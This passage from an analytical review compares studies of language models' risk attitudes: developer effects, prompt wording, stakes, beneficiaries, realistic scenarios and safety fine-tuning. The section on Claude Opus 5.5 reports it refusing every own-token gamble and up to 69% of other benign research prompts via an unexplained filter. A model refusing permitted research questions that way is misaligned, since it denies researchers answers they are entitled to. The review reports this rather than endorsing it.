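Across every possible pair of models, the estimates for two models from the same developer differ by 0.0023 on average, and those for two models from different developers differ by 0.0029. Without Ministral, the second figure falls to 0.0022, so models from different developers then differ no more than models from the same one.

An analysis of variance makes the same comparison more formally. It divides the variation between the developers' averages by the variation among the models of each developer:

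F = [Σ n_d · (b_d − b)² / 5] / [Σ (β − b_d)² / 6]

Here b_d is a developer's average, n_d is its number of models and b is the average over all twelve models. The top sum runs over the six developers and the bottom sum over the twelve models. Each sum is divided by its degrees of freedom, which are 5 for the top (six developers minus one) and 6 for the bottom (twelve models minus six developers).

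With β in thousandths, the sum in the numerator of F is 51.2 and the sum in the denominator is 23.1. F is therefore 10.2/3.85, or about 2.7. If developers made no difference, an F at least this large would occur about 13% of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level or even at 10%. Rounding all twelve estimates to three decimals gives an F of 2.5 and a probability of about 15%. Without Ministral, F drops to about 1.0 on 4 and 6 degrees of freedom, which is what chance would produce on average.

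This calculation is only illustrative. It uses rounded values for five models, treats these conveniently available models as a random sample, and assumes that models vary equally within each developer, which can't be confirmed with only two or three models from each. Buchanan and Foster did not publish such a test.

The data are compatible with a large developer effect and with none, so the result does not show that developers are alike either. The same figures give an estimate of about 46% for the share of variance in β that developers account for, but a rough 95% interval runs from 0% to 90%. Leaving out Ministral cuts the estimate to about 1%. If developers did account for 46%, a test on a sample of this size would be significant at the 5% level only a little over a quarter of the time.

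### Developers under different wordings

Wording adds to the difficulty. Buchanan and Foster's three prompts changed β a great deal in some of the open-weight models, and the averages for their developers change with it:

| Developer | Original prompt | Compact prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI (one model) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Meta (two models) | 0.0070 | 0.0026 | 0.0045 |
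| Google (two Gemma models) | 0.0062 | 0.0055 | 0.0050 |
| Alibaba (two models) | 0.0032 | 0.0036 | 0.0028 |

Mistral ranks as the most risk-averse of the four developers under the original prompt, but Google ranks first under the other two. Meta ranks second under the original prompt, last under the next and second under the third. A buyer who ranked the companies by the original prompt would therefore have the wrong ranking for users who word the question differently.

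The seven models do not clearly differ in risk preference once variation in wording is taken into account. If we treat the three prompts as a small sample of the ways a person might ask, the variation between models is only 1.2 times what the shifts from prompt to prompt would produce alone. A ratio that high would arise by chance about 37% of the time. Most of the instability across prompts comes from Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B. Among the other five models, the ratio is about 8, which would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This second result somewhat overstates the evidence because it excludes two models based on their behavior, but it still suggests that some models have a risk attitude that persists across wordings.

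The strongest evidence for a difference between developers comes from comparing Google and Alibaba. Both Gemma models have a higher β than both Qwen3 models under every prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also has a higher β than the Qwen3 models under the one prompt it answered. But the two Qwen3 models are different sizes of the same release, so their similarity may reflect Qwen3 more than Alibaba's models in general. If the four Gemma and Qwen3 models were ranked at random, the two Gemma models would take the top two places one time in six. The chance of finding such a pattern between some pair of developers is higher, because there are several pairs in which it could have appeared.

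### Nine newer models

Mikaelson and colleagues tested nine models from eight developers, most of them newer than Buchanan and Foster's. The table gives two of their baseline measures. One is the certainty equivalent on the token ladder when the model plays for itself, with its 95% interval. The other is the risk premium on a bare gamble with an even chance of $8 or nothing, which has no game or beneficiary attached. (The paper reports this gamble on a normalised scale, and the table converts it to a premium.)

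| Developer | Model | Certainty equivalent, own tokens | Premium, $8 or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 (8.96 to 9.20) | 10% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) | 6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) | 5% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) | 5% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-8B | 9.50 (9.02 to 9.98) | no usable estimate |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5.2 | 9.50 (9.35 to 9.65) | 31% |
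| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 9.60 (9.39 to 9.81) | 20% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 (9.45 to 10.00) | 7% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 (10.01 to 10.57) | 15% |

Seven of the nine models score between 9.50 and 9.64 on the token ladder. A risk-neutral model can score anywhere from 9.5 to 10.5 depending on how it breaks ties, so Llama's 10.44 does not prove that it is risk-seeking. Only Claude Opus 5 is clearly outside that range, by less than half a token.

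The models differ much more on the bare dollar gamble, and their order changes. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Llama 4 Maverick are all more cautious than Claude Opus 5 there. The 5% premiums of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash may only reflect the ladder's steps, because both models switch right next to the expected value on every ladder. GLM-5.2 is the most striking case, since it looks risk-neutral when it plays for its own tokens but gives up almost a third of the expected value when the gamble is in dollars. Ranking developers by one of these columns would be little help in predicting the other.

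Even so, the token scores of these nine models vary less than those of OpenAI's models alone. Mikaelson and colleagues also ran the token gamble on fifteen OpenAI models, from the GPT-4 generation to GPT-5.6, and averaged each model's score over several ways of asking. GPT-5.4 nano scored 7.06, the full-size GPT-4.1 scored 7.57 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 10.02. The spread within OpenAI was almost 3 tokens, compared with 1.34 across the eight developers in the table. The two sets of scores are not fully comparable, because the OpenAI series spans several years and ran without built-in reasoning, while the nine newer models used each provider's default. Still, the spread shows how much an estimate of OpenAI's attitude to risk would depend on which of its models was tested.

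### Risk profiles and the two Claude models

Mikaelson and colleagues combine 21 situations into a profile for each model. Eight use the token game with different beneficiaries and consequences, and thirteen are realistic scenarios about subjects such as medicine, investment and the model's own computing power. The main figure in a profile is the level, the average position at which the model switches from the gamble to the sure amount. A level of 0.5 is risk-neutral, and lower values are risk-averse.

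Every model except Qwen3-8B has a level on the risk-averse side of 0.5. Several are close to 0.5, and some of their distance from it probably comes from choosing the sure amount in ties. Qwen3-8B gave usable answers in only six of the 21 situations, so its neutral level is weak evidence that it is risk-neutral.

Claude Opus 5 is considerably more risk-averse than the other frontier models. It was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen realistic scenarios, whereas Claude Sonnet 5's risk preferences did not clearly differ in any scenario from those it showed when given only numbers. Both are Anthropic models of the same generation, so if the developer determined risk aversion, we would expect to see it in both.

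Whether Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 is more cautious also depends on the question. On the $8 gamble, Opus 5 has a premium of 10% and Sonnet 5 has one of 6%. The order reverses in a separate series of dollar gambles, where the prompt states the expected value and asks for reasons. With an even chance of $5 or $15, Sonnet 5 gives up about 10% of the expected value and Opus 5 about 5%. Opus 5 is therefore the cautious exception in realistic scenarios and, slightly, on the token ladder, but not in every test.

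The profiles also show whether a model switches abruptly or gradually as the sure amount rises. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several situations, while the other models rarely or never did. All three come from Chinese developers, and Mikaelson and colleagues included them partly to see whether different training regimes and governance contexts matter. It would be premature to infer a national pattern, because each of these developers has only one model in the panel and Qwen3-8B, which is also Chinese, rarely or never switched gradually.

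### What Claude Opus 5.5's refusals do to the comparison

Anthropic's newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, is missing from Mikaelson and colleagues' profiles because of its refusals. It refused every call in which the tokens were its own, even when they had no stated use. It refused 69% of calls when it was choosing for a person, 70% in scenarios about AI systems and 33% in scenarios about human affairs. It also refused up to 33% of calls on gambles with no context. On the same prompts, Claude Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused none of its 18,150.

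The evidence does not support the description of Claude Opus 5.5 in the paper's introduction as showing "more extreme risk aversion". A refusal is not a choice between the two options, so it does not show caution the way taking the sure amount does. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reasons, and their rate depended heavily on which option the prompt put first. The size and spread of the gamble did not explain them. The filter may well have reacted to the wording rather than the risk.

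The effect of missing answers on an estimate depends on how many there are. Suppose researchers ask a model the same question 100 times, and it refuses 33 times and chooses the gamble the other 67 times. Even if all 33 missing answers had been for the sure amount, the model would still have chosen the gamble most of the time. But if it refuses 69 times and chooses the gamble 31 times, the share of sure choices could be anywhere from 0% to 69%. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which that share crosses 50%, so it can't be located when this many answers are missing.

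Excluding Claude Opus 5.5 is reasonable, but it leaves the comparison of developers incomplete, because Anthropic's results then rest on the two models that always answered. If the filter mostly blocked calls in which Claude Opus 5.5 would have chosen the sure amount, the results understate the risk aversion of Anthropic's models. If the filter reacted to phrases such as an AI system's "autonomy", the missing answers may be unrelated to risk. Users would encounter the refusals in either case, so a comparison of developers should report them alongside the estimates of risk aversion.

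### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues offer a different way to group models. They asked each of 20 models 324 questions, which combined three basic pairs of gambles with the changes of order, framing, explanation and format described earlier. For every pair of models, they correlated how often each model chose a given option across the questions. A correlation near 1 means that the two models' choices varied in nearly the same way from question to question.

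The seven leading commercial models fall into two clusters, models trained to reason and conversational models. Correlations between models in the same cluster are all above 0.8, and most are about 0.9 or higher. Correlations between a reasoning model and a conversational one are typically about 0.6 or lower. The open-weight models fall into the same two clusters.

| Developer | Reasoning cluster | Conversational cluster |
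|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-30B-Instruct |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo-3-7B-Think, Olmo-3-32B-Think | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
| Anthropic | none tested | Claude Haiku 4.5 |

Five of the six developers have models in both clusters, which makes the study more informative about developers than a larger collection with one model from each would be. GPT-5.1's choices are closer to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro than to those of GPT-4.1, whereas the reverse would be expected if the developer shaped these choices more than the type of model did.

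The clusters also remained distinct when the researchers simulated 1,000 new sets of answers from the observed choice frequencies. In a second check, they tried three different opening phrases on four reasoning models and four conversational ones. The average correlation was 0.91 between reasoning models and 0.31 between a reasoning model and a conversational one.

Neither cluster's choices closely matched those of the 360 people who answered the same questions. Among the commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. The reasoning models matched people less closely than the conversational models did because they mostly chose the option with the higher expected value, a rule that had a correlation of only 0.14 with the human answers.

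These results are limited evidence about risk aversion. A correlation shows whether two models react to the same changes in the question, but models that react alike can still differ in how much risk they accept. Three pairs of gambles are too few to rule out such differences. The sample is also less varied than the count of 20 models suggests, because six of them are intermediate training checkpoints of the Olmo 3 models.

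The clusters also can't explain the range of β in Buchanan and Foster's table. Their twelve models all answered directly, which puts them in or near the conversational cluster, yet their β values differ almost fourfold. Ge and colleagues do show that a comparison of developers can be badly misleading if it mixes the two types of model. Someone who tested GPT-5.1 against Gemini 2.5 Flash might conclude that OpenAI's models follow expected value more closely than Google's. The same person would conclude the reverse from testing GPT-4.1 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

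### Why one study finds risk aversion and another near-neutrality

Buchanan and Foster find that all models are risk-averse, while Mikaelson and colleagues find that most current models are close to risk-neutral. The studies differ in model generation, how the models reply and what the questions are about, and each difference explains part of the gap.

The clearest evidence that estimates vary with model generation comes from OpenAI. On the same token gamble, with the same set of reply formats, the full-size GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested older models from seven developers on their 21 situations. The models' levels ranged from 0.17 for GPT-4o, the most cautious, to 0.46 for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o also has the highest β of the five API models in Buchanan and Foster's table. It therefore appears cautious under two very different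 methods, which is some reassurance that both measure something real.

Model generation can't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, because Qwen3-8B appears in both. Its β of 0.0031 on the portfolio menus implies a risk premium of roughly 28% on a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation. But its score of 9.5 on the token ladder is risk-neutral.

The difference may come from how the models replied, but the effect of reasoning seems to depend on the task. Buchanan and Foster took Qwen3-8B's first token as its choice, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues left reasoning at the provider's default. Writing out its reasons raised Qwen3-8B's β slightly, and reasoning had mixed effects in the other small models. On the token ladder, reasoning brought older OpenAI models closer to risk neutrality. A short calculation gives one obvious answer to a token gamble,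 while a choice from a menu of returns and standard deviations depends on how much weight the model gives the deviations.

The newer models provide good evidence that the investment setting matters. In 20 of the 21 situations, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each chose almost exactly as they did when given bare numbers. All three became more cautious in the remaining one, in which a pension fund manager chooses between a steady fund and a riskier one with a higher average return. Buchanan and Foster ask all their questions about an "annual financial portfolio", so they may have picked the subject on which models are most likely to show risk aversion.

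The two findings are therefore compatible. It is fair to call older or smaller models risk-averse when they answer investment questions immediately, and to call most current models nearly risk-neutral when they reason about abstract gambles. Neither study tested a model like GPT-5.6 Sol on the portfolio menus, so it is unclear how large β would be for the models people now use most.

### A study that could settle the question

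A proper test of whether risk preferences differ between developers would need several models from each. It would give every model the same menus, in many wordings and with the options in both orders, and use one reply mode throughout. Users cannot switch off reasoning in several current models, so the practical choice is probably each provider's default, with models that do not reason analysed separately.

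A multilevel model could then divide the variation in the estimates among its sources:

β(d, m, w) = μ + D(d) + M(d, m) + W(w) + I(d, m, w) + error

Here μ is the overall average, D is the part shared by all models from developer d, and M is the part specific to model m. W is the effect of wording w on every model, and I is the extra effect of that wording on model m. The variance of D as a share of the combined variance of D and M measures how much of the variation between models is associated with their developers. A share near zero would mean that a buyer could infer almost nothing about a model's risk preferences from its developer. Averaging over many wordings keeps an extreme result from a single prompt, such as Ministral's, from being mistaken for a trait of the developer.

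The number of models per developer matters more for detecting differences between developers than the number of answers per model. Suppose developers account for 30% of the variation between models, and each model's β is known precisely. With two models from each of six developers, an analysis of variance at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 16% of the time. More answers from the same twelve models would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of models. The chance of detection would rise to about 62% with six models per developer and about 80% with ten.

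Ten models from one developer may also be hard to find, and they will not all be independent, because different sizes of one release can share training data and methods. Such models provide less evidence about a developer than separately developed ones. The estimates would also need a finer scale than the token ladder, which gives half the models the same score of 9.5 and so can't detect small differences between developers.

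The analysis also needs to account for release dates. In the closest existing study to this design, Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven developers. The newer model chose the option with the lower expected value less often in every pair except Zhipu's GLM. If a sample included recent models from OpenAI and older ones from Meta, that trend alone could produce a difference between the two companies.

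## How stakes, beneficiary and subject matter change the answer

A fair comparison of models also has to keep the stakes, beneficiary and subject matter the same. A model may accept a gamble over $10 and refuse one over $10 million, or choose differently for itself than for a person. Unlike rewording, these changes can justify a different answer, since there can be good reason to gamble with lunch money but not with a pension. Replacing "50%" with "5 in 10 times" shouldn't change the answer, because both describe the same gamble.

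If a model's risk preference changes with the situation, a single number can't describe it. Mikaelson and colleagues want every model's choices to be stable when a question is reworded, but they don't claim that every model should treat different kinds of decision alike. A model that does is easier to predict from a short test. One that responds to the situation may serve its user better, but a researcher has to test it in many more situations to know what it will do.

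### Stakes from $10 to $10 million

Mikaelson and colleagues measured the effect of stakes by offering six models gambles with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times the expected value. The smallest gamble paid $5 or $15, and the largest paid $5 million or $15 million. The prompt stated the expected value, so cautious answers did not result from failing to calculate it.

In four of the six models, the premium on these gambles rose with the stakes, whereas under constant relative risk aversion it would be the same at every scale. The last two columns show the values of r that would produce each premium, though the study does not estimate r itself.

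| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Implied r at $10 | Implied r at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.7 | 1.9 |

At the top of the range, GPT-5.6 Sol would give up about $800,000 of average payoff to avoid the gamble, and Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about $2.4 million. The risk premiums of Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of zero across the whole range.

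A premium that rises with the stakes can be reasonable. Someone with logarithmic utility and $100,000 in savings would give up almost nothing to avoid the $10 gamble, because $5 more or less hardly changes their wealth. They would give up about 13% of the expected payoff to avoid the $10 million one. GPT-5.6 Sol's premiums are roughly the same as this person's.

The premiums at $10 are harder to justify. Claude Sonnet 5 gives up 10% of the expected value to avoid a gamble between $5 and $15. A person with logarithmic utility would do that only if they had about $3 in savings. The 5% premiums of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would require savings of about $15.

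People respond to stakes too, but Holt and Laury found a clear effect only when the money was real. Most of their participants faced the large real payoffs only after making low-payment and hypothetical choices, so practice or earlier winnings might have affected the result. Holt and Laury later collected new data without this problem, and larger cash payoffs again made people more risk-averse. *Varying the scale of financial incentives under real and hypothetical conditions* (Holt and Laury, 2001) argues that people facing hypothetical payoffs may be unable to imagine how they would behave when a great deal is at stake.

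The four models therefore look more like people playing for cash than like people answering a hypothetical question, although the models' payoffs were all hypothetical. The contrast with people answering hypothetically is weaker than it seems, because Holt and Laury multiplied payoffs by at most 90 and the test on models multiplied them by a million. If Gemini's premium rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase, multiplying the stakes by 90 would add only about 3 percentage points, which could easily go undetected in a list of ten choices.

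### Choosing for someone else

Mikaelson and colleagues used the token ladder, with its even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, to test whether a model's choices depend on who benefits. In one version the model chose for itself, and in the others it estimated what a human or another AI would prefer and chose on their behalf.

The table gives the change in certainty equivalent, in tokens. Negative numbers mean more caution. The first two columns compare each beneficiary with the model itself. The third shows the effect of adding to the prompt that each of the human's tokens was worth $10.

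| Model | For a human | For another AI | For a human, after adding money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −1.82 | −0.41 | +0.39 |
| GLM-5.2 | −1.14 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Claude Opus 5 | −1.10 | +0.37 | no clear change |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.84 | −0.57 | no clear change |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.39 | no clear change | −0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | no clear change | no clear change | −0.35 |
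| Claude Sonnet 5 | no clear change | no clear change | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | no clear change | no clear change | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

Five of the nine models were more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves, and none was bolder. Most of the changes are smaller than the ladder's one-token steps, which means that a model switched some of its answers at one or two sure amounts but its attitude to risk did not change much.

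The more cautious answers may simply be good guesses about people's risk preferences. Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 valued the human's gamble at 7.76, 7.98 and 8.34 tokens, which correspond to an r of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.21. All three values of r are in the range that Holt and Laury call slightly risk averse, as is their median participant at low real stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer of 9.5 would be a poor guess about that participant. Even if a guess is accurate, it doesn't follow that a delegate should act on it.

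The researchers also told models that the tokens would determine how many extra processor cores the model or another AI received, or how strongly a later adjustment would push its responses toward helpful and aligned behaviour. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent for its own tokens fell by 0.51 when they determined the number of cores and by 1.06 when they determined the strength of the adjustment. Kimi K3's fell by 0.29 and 0.73 respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not react to either.

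Adding a consequence clearly changed the certainty equivalent in 20 of the 42 usable comparisons, including those with money, and 18 of those changes were toward caution. Some of this caution may have little to do with risk. The prompt said that more tokens would bring more cores but gave no exchange rate, so a model could reasonably assume that the first few cores would help more than the last few.

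The effects of beneficiary and money seem to be additive. Gemini became 0.39 tokens more cautious when it chose for a human and another 0.67 when the tokens were worth money. Comparing its choices for its own tokens directly with those for a human's money gives a difference of 1.06. Kimi K3's two effects go in opposite directions, and their sum also matches the direct comparison to within a few hundredths of a token. If this holds more widely, researchers could measure each effect separately instead of testing every combination.

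### A baseline made only of numbers

Comparing risk preferences across subjects is harder than comparing them across beneficiaries, because realistic decisions come with their own units and payoffs. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, a new curriculum has an even chance of raising a school district's average test score to 82 or lowering it to 58. The expected score is 70, so even a superintendent who would accept a certain 58 to avoid the gamble has a premium of only 17%. In another scenario, an AI system could end up with 50 million users or 2 million, and the premium can reach 92%, so a premium of 15% is mild there but extreme in the school scenario.

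The researchers therefore record where the certainty equivalent (CE) falls between the gamble's low payoff (L) and high payoff (H):

u = (CE − L) / (H − L)

A model's level is an average of these u values, so a level of 0.5 is also risk-neutral. This puts every scenario on the same scale, but a model may still be more cautious when a gamble is large or widely spread.

To estimate that effect, they gave each model sixteen dollar gambles with no story or beneficiary. The expected values were $4, $20, $100 and $200, and the standard deviations were 15%, 40%, 70% and 100% of the expected value. They used the answers to fit a formula that predicts u for any such gamble within these ranges. The effect of a scenario is the observed u minus the u the formula predicts for a gamble with the same expected value and standard deviation.

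The baseline is informative on its own. The table converts u back into premiums for two of the widest gambles.

| Model | Premium on $8 or nothing | Premium on $400 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 17% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31% | 68% |

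GLM-5.2 would exchange a 50% chance of $400 for a sure $65. Llama's risk premium more than doubles between the two gambles, although it was close to risk-neutral from $10 to $10 million in the stakes test. The narrower spread of the gambles in the stakes test can't explain the difference, because Llama was clearly cautious about bare gambles at both the narrowest and the widest spreads. A more likely reason is that the stakes prompt stated the expected value and asked for reasoning.

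A baseline in dollars suits a scenario about crops or processor speeds only if the unit makes no difference. Mikaelson and colleagues checked this by repeating some of the gambles in tokens. The results agreed for six of the eight models with a usable baseline, but Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were closer to neutral with tokens than with dollars. Llama was bolder than its baseline in all 21 situations, but its u was within 0.05 of neutral in 20 of them. The gap arose because bare dollar amounts had made Llama cautious, not because the scenarios made it reckless.

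### Thirteen realistic scenarios

Six of the realistic scenarios are about human affairs: a treatment for a neurological disease, a pension fund, crops in a drought, a subway extension, a school curriculum and the release of wolves into a damaged ecosystem. The other seven put the model in charge of something that affects an AI system, such as its processing speed, energy supply, user ratings or freedom to act without human review. In every scenario, one option has a guaranteed result, and the other has an even chance of a better or worse one.

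The story hardly changed the answers of most current models, with Claude Opus 5 the main exception. Its premium was above 20%, the level Mikaelson and colleagues treat as strong risk aversion, in six of the thirteen scenarios. Compared with the baseline, the story made it more cautious in nine. The second count better measures the effect of subject matter, because the premium in the school scenario can't exceed 17%, so the first count could never include it.

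Subject matter can have a much larger effect than the beneficiary. Choosing for a human lowered Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.10 tokens, or 5.5% of the distance between the gamble's two payoffs. A story about AI autonomy lowered it by 44% of the distance between the payoffs in that scenario. The gamble there gave the model an even chance of making either 80 or 10 of every 100 decisions without human review, and Claude Opus 5 preferred almost any guaranteed number to the gamble.

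This is probably not risk aversion in the usual sense. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 took a guaranteed 14 decisions and wrote that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake. If a chooser does not value autonomy, a premium measured in decisions is not a sacrifice. It also treated possible errors in the riskier framework as a reason to distrust that framework even if the gamble succeeded. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol compared the expected 45 decisions with a guaranteed 34 and took the gamble. The models seem to differ over whether more independent decisions are desirable at least as much as over risk.

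Older models responded to the story more often. It changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices in 13 of the 21 situations and GPT-4o's in 10, but their successors' choices in only one. In those cases, the older models had usually calculated the expected value correctly but then chose against it because of the story. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that did not discuss the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

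### The pension fund

Only one scenario, about the retirement savings of public school teachers, changed the choices of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A fund manager chooses between a fund with a steady annual return for the next decade and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year, an average of 7%. GPT-5.6 Sol still took a steady 5.5% in one answer, and Gemini took a steady 5%.

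Both models cited the security of the teachers' retirement, but Claude Opus 5 gave a fuller argument when it chose a steady 5%. It calculated that an investor with logarithmic utility would value the risky fund at about 6.9%, then explained why a pension fund should be more careful than that investor. It said that the pension fund owes fixed benefits, that a shortfall would fall on people who can't easily absorb it, and that a surplus would bring the teachers little. It added that the manager gets only one draw, so good and bad results can't average out.

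These are sensible reasons, but Claude Opus 5 chose the risky fund in another answer to the same offer. It argued that 5% is also below what pension funds typically assume they will earn, so the steady fund would guarantee a shortfall. It added that even an investor with an r of 10 would find the risky fund as attractive as a guaranteed return of about 5.9%.

That last figure is correct for a single year but wrong for this scenario, in which the good or bad return lasts for ten years. Each dollar then grows to $3.11 or $1.22, and an investor with an r of 10 would consider the fund equivalent to a steady 2.8% return. Anyone with an r above about 2.8 should prefer the steady 5%. Compounding also raises the risk-neutral point from 7% to 8%, the steady return that would produce the average final value of $2.16. The neutral point is 7% only for someone who cares about the average annual rate instead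 of the final amount of money.

Mikaelson and colleagues found 82 answers in which the model calculated something more specific than expected value, such as wealth after compounding, and 74 of them were about the pension fund. In most of the 82, the model still chose the option with the higher expected value, so the more specific calculation did not always lead to caution.

The stated reasons may not be what determined the choice. The researchers read the explanations in the models' answers, not a record of the computation behind them, and they warn that such explanations are "famously unfaithful". Claude Opus 5, for example, cited the risk of a shortfall to defend opposite choices in its two answers. A better test would change one feature at a time. If the ten-year commitment causes the caution, shortening it to one year should make the model less cautious. If the cause is the duty to the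 teachers, replacing them with a wealthy private investor should have that effect.

### From portfolios to other decisions

Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that preferences estimated from portfolio menus "need not summarize behavior outside" that kind of choice. The pension results suggest, for example, that a β from portfolio menus could overstate how cautious a model would be about crops or a subway line.

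Earlier models also chose differently depending on the subject, even when the odds were the same. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) gave models including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 three options with equal expected values: a sure gain of 0.5, a 50% chance of 1 and a 25% chance of 2. When the options were ways to win a tied championship game, the models took the safe one 89% of the time. When they were ways to advance a career, the models took it 42% of the time. In versions about avoiding losses, they took the safe option 8% of the time for the game and 87% of the time for the career.

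Payne attributes these reversals to the language of each scenario, and the effect of gains and losses disappeared when two of the models were given the options in purely mathematical form. But the scenarios differ in more than language. In the losing version of the game, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, so preventing half a point of further damage would not help, while an all-out attack makes sense. The results are good evidence that the subject changes what models choose, but weaker evidence that the models are biased.

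People's risk attitudes also vary by domain, and Buchanan and Foster cite *How General Are Risk Preferences?* by Liran Einav and colleagues (2012) among the evidence for this. Mikaelson and colleagues, who cite the same study, give the example of someone who gambles with money but not with their health. Payne describes an experiment by Hermanns and Kokot in seven European countries, in which people were more risk-averse about health than in equivalent scenarios about a bomb. So a model that behaves differently in medicine and finance is not unusual by human standards, and a human benchmark from one domain may be wrong for another.

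A useful report would give the size of the gamble, the beneficiary and the subject along with the premium, and should include at least one test close to the intended use. A firm that wants a model to manage crop insurance learns little from its choices on a portfolio menu, and the same is true of $10 gambles for someone with a large pension.

Whether a model avoids or seeks risk seems to vary less across situations than how strongly it does so. In Mikaelson and colleagues' 21 situations, no model was clearly risk-averse in one and clearly risk-seeking in another. But all of those gambles had even odds. People often seek risk when a gain is large but unlikely, as with a lottery ticket, and it is still unknown whether these models would too.

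## How training shapes the risk attitude, and how it can be changed

Developers train a language model in stages, any of which might change how it chooses under risk. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. Developers also train many recent models heavily on mathematics and other problems with checkable solutions. Safety training may make models cautious, while mathematics training may instead make them choose the option with the highest expected value.

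### Fine-tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

The main evidence that safety training makes models cautious comes from Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*. The paper is a later version of their study of 30 models and now covers 50. Each model answered five kinds of question 100 times:

- whether it is risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving
- how willing it is to take risks, from 0 to 10
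- how much of $10 it would invest in an asset with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake
- which of six gambles it prefers, from a sure 28 (option A) to an even chance of 2 or 70 (option F)
- how much it would put into a stock index fund instead of Treasury bonds, from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything)

The asset in the earlier version had an average return of zero. The new asset's average return depends on how its ambiguous description is read. If the winnings come on top of the returned stake, each dollar invested gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral investor should invest everything. If the winnings include the stake, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, and the same investor should invest nothing. This ambiguity may explain why OpenAI's o1-preview invested $4.10 on average with a standard deviation of $4.85. That is nearly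 the largest standard deviation possible for that average, so the model must almost always have invested close to everything or close to nothing.

To test the effect of training directly, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, by continuing its training on 178 questions, each with a good and a bad answer. About 60 questions covered each of three principles (harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty). They trained one version of the model on each principle and one on all three.

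| Version of Mistral 7B | Calls itself risk-averse | Willingness to take risks (0–10) | Invested, of $10 | Gamble chosen (1 = safest, 6 = riskiest) | Share in stocks (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 6.28 | $5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 100% | 6.27 | $3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 100% | 7.02 | $4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 100% | 6.03 | $3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 100% | 4.05 | $1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

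The version trained on all three principles took less risk than the original in every task, but the other versions were less consistent. The version trained for helpfulness always called itself risk-averse, yet it rated its willingness to take risks higher than the original rated its own, and it invested more in stocks. The version trained for honesty also invested more in stocks. The paper's claim that training for each principle "systematically increases risk aversion" is therefore too strong.

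Some of the changes may reflect a habit of answering "B" rather than a change in risk attitude. Three of the fine-tuned versions chose the second gamble, option B, in all 100 answers, which such a habit would explain as well as risk aversion would. The paper describes shuffling the options only for the question about labels. With constant relative risk aversion, choosing the second gamble requires an r between about 1.2 and 3.5. But the version trained on all three principles also invested $1.05, which implies an r of about 0.6 if the winnings come on top of the stake. In that case, no single r fits both of its answers.

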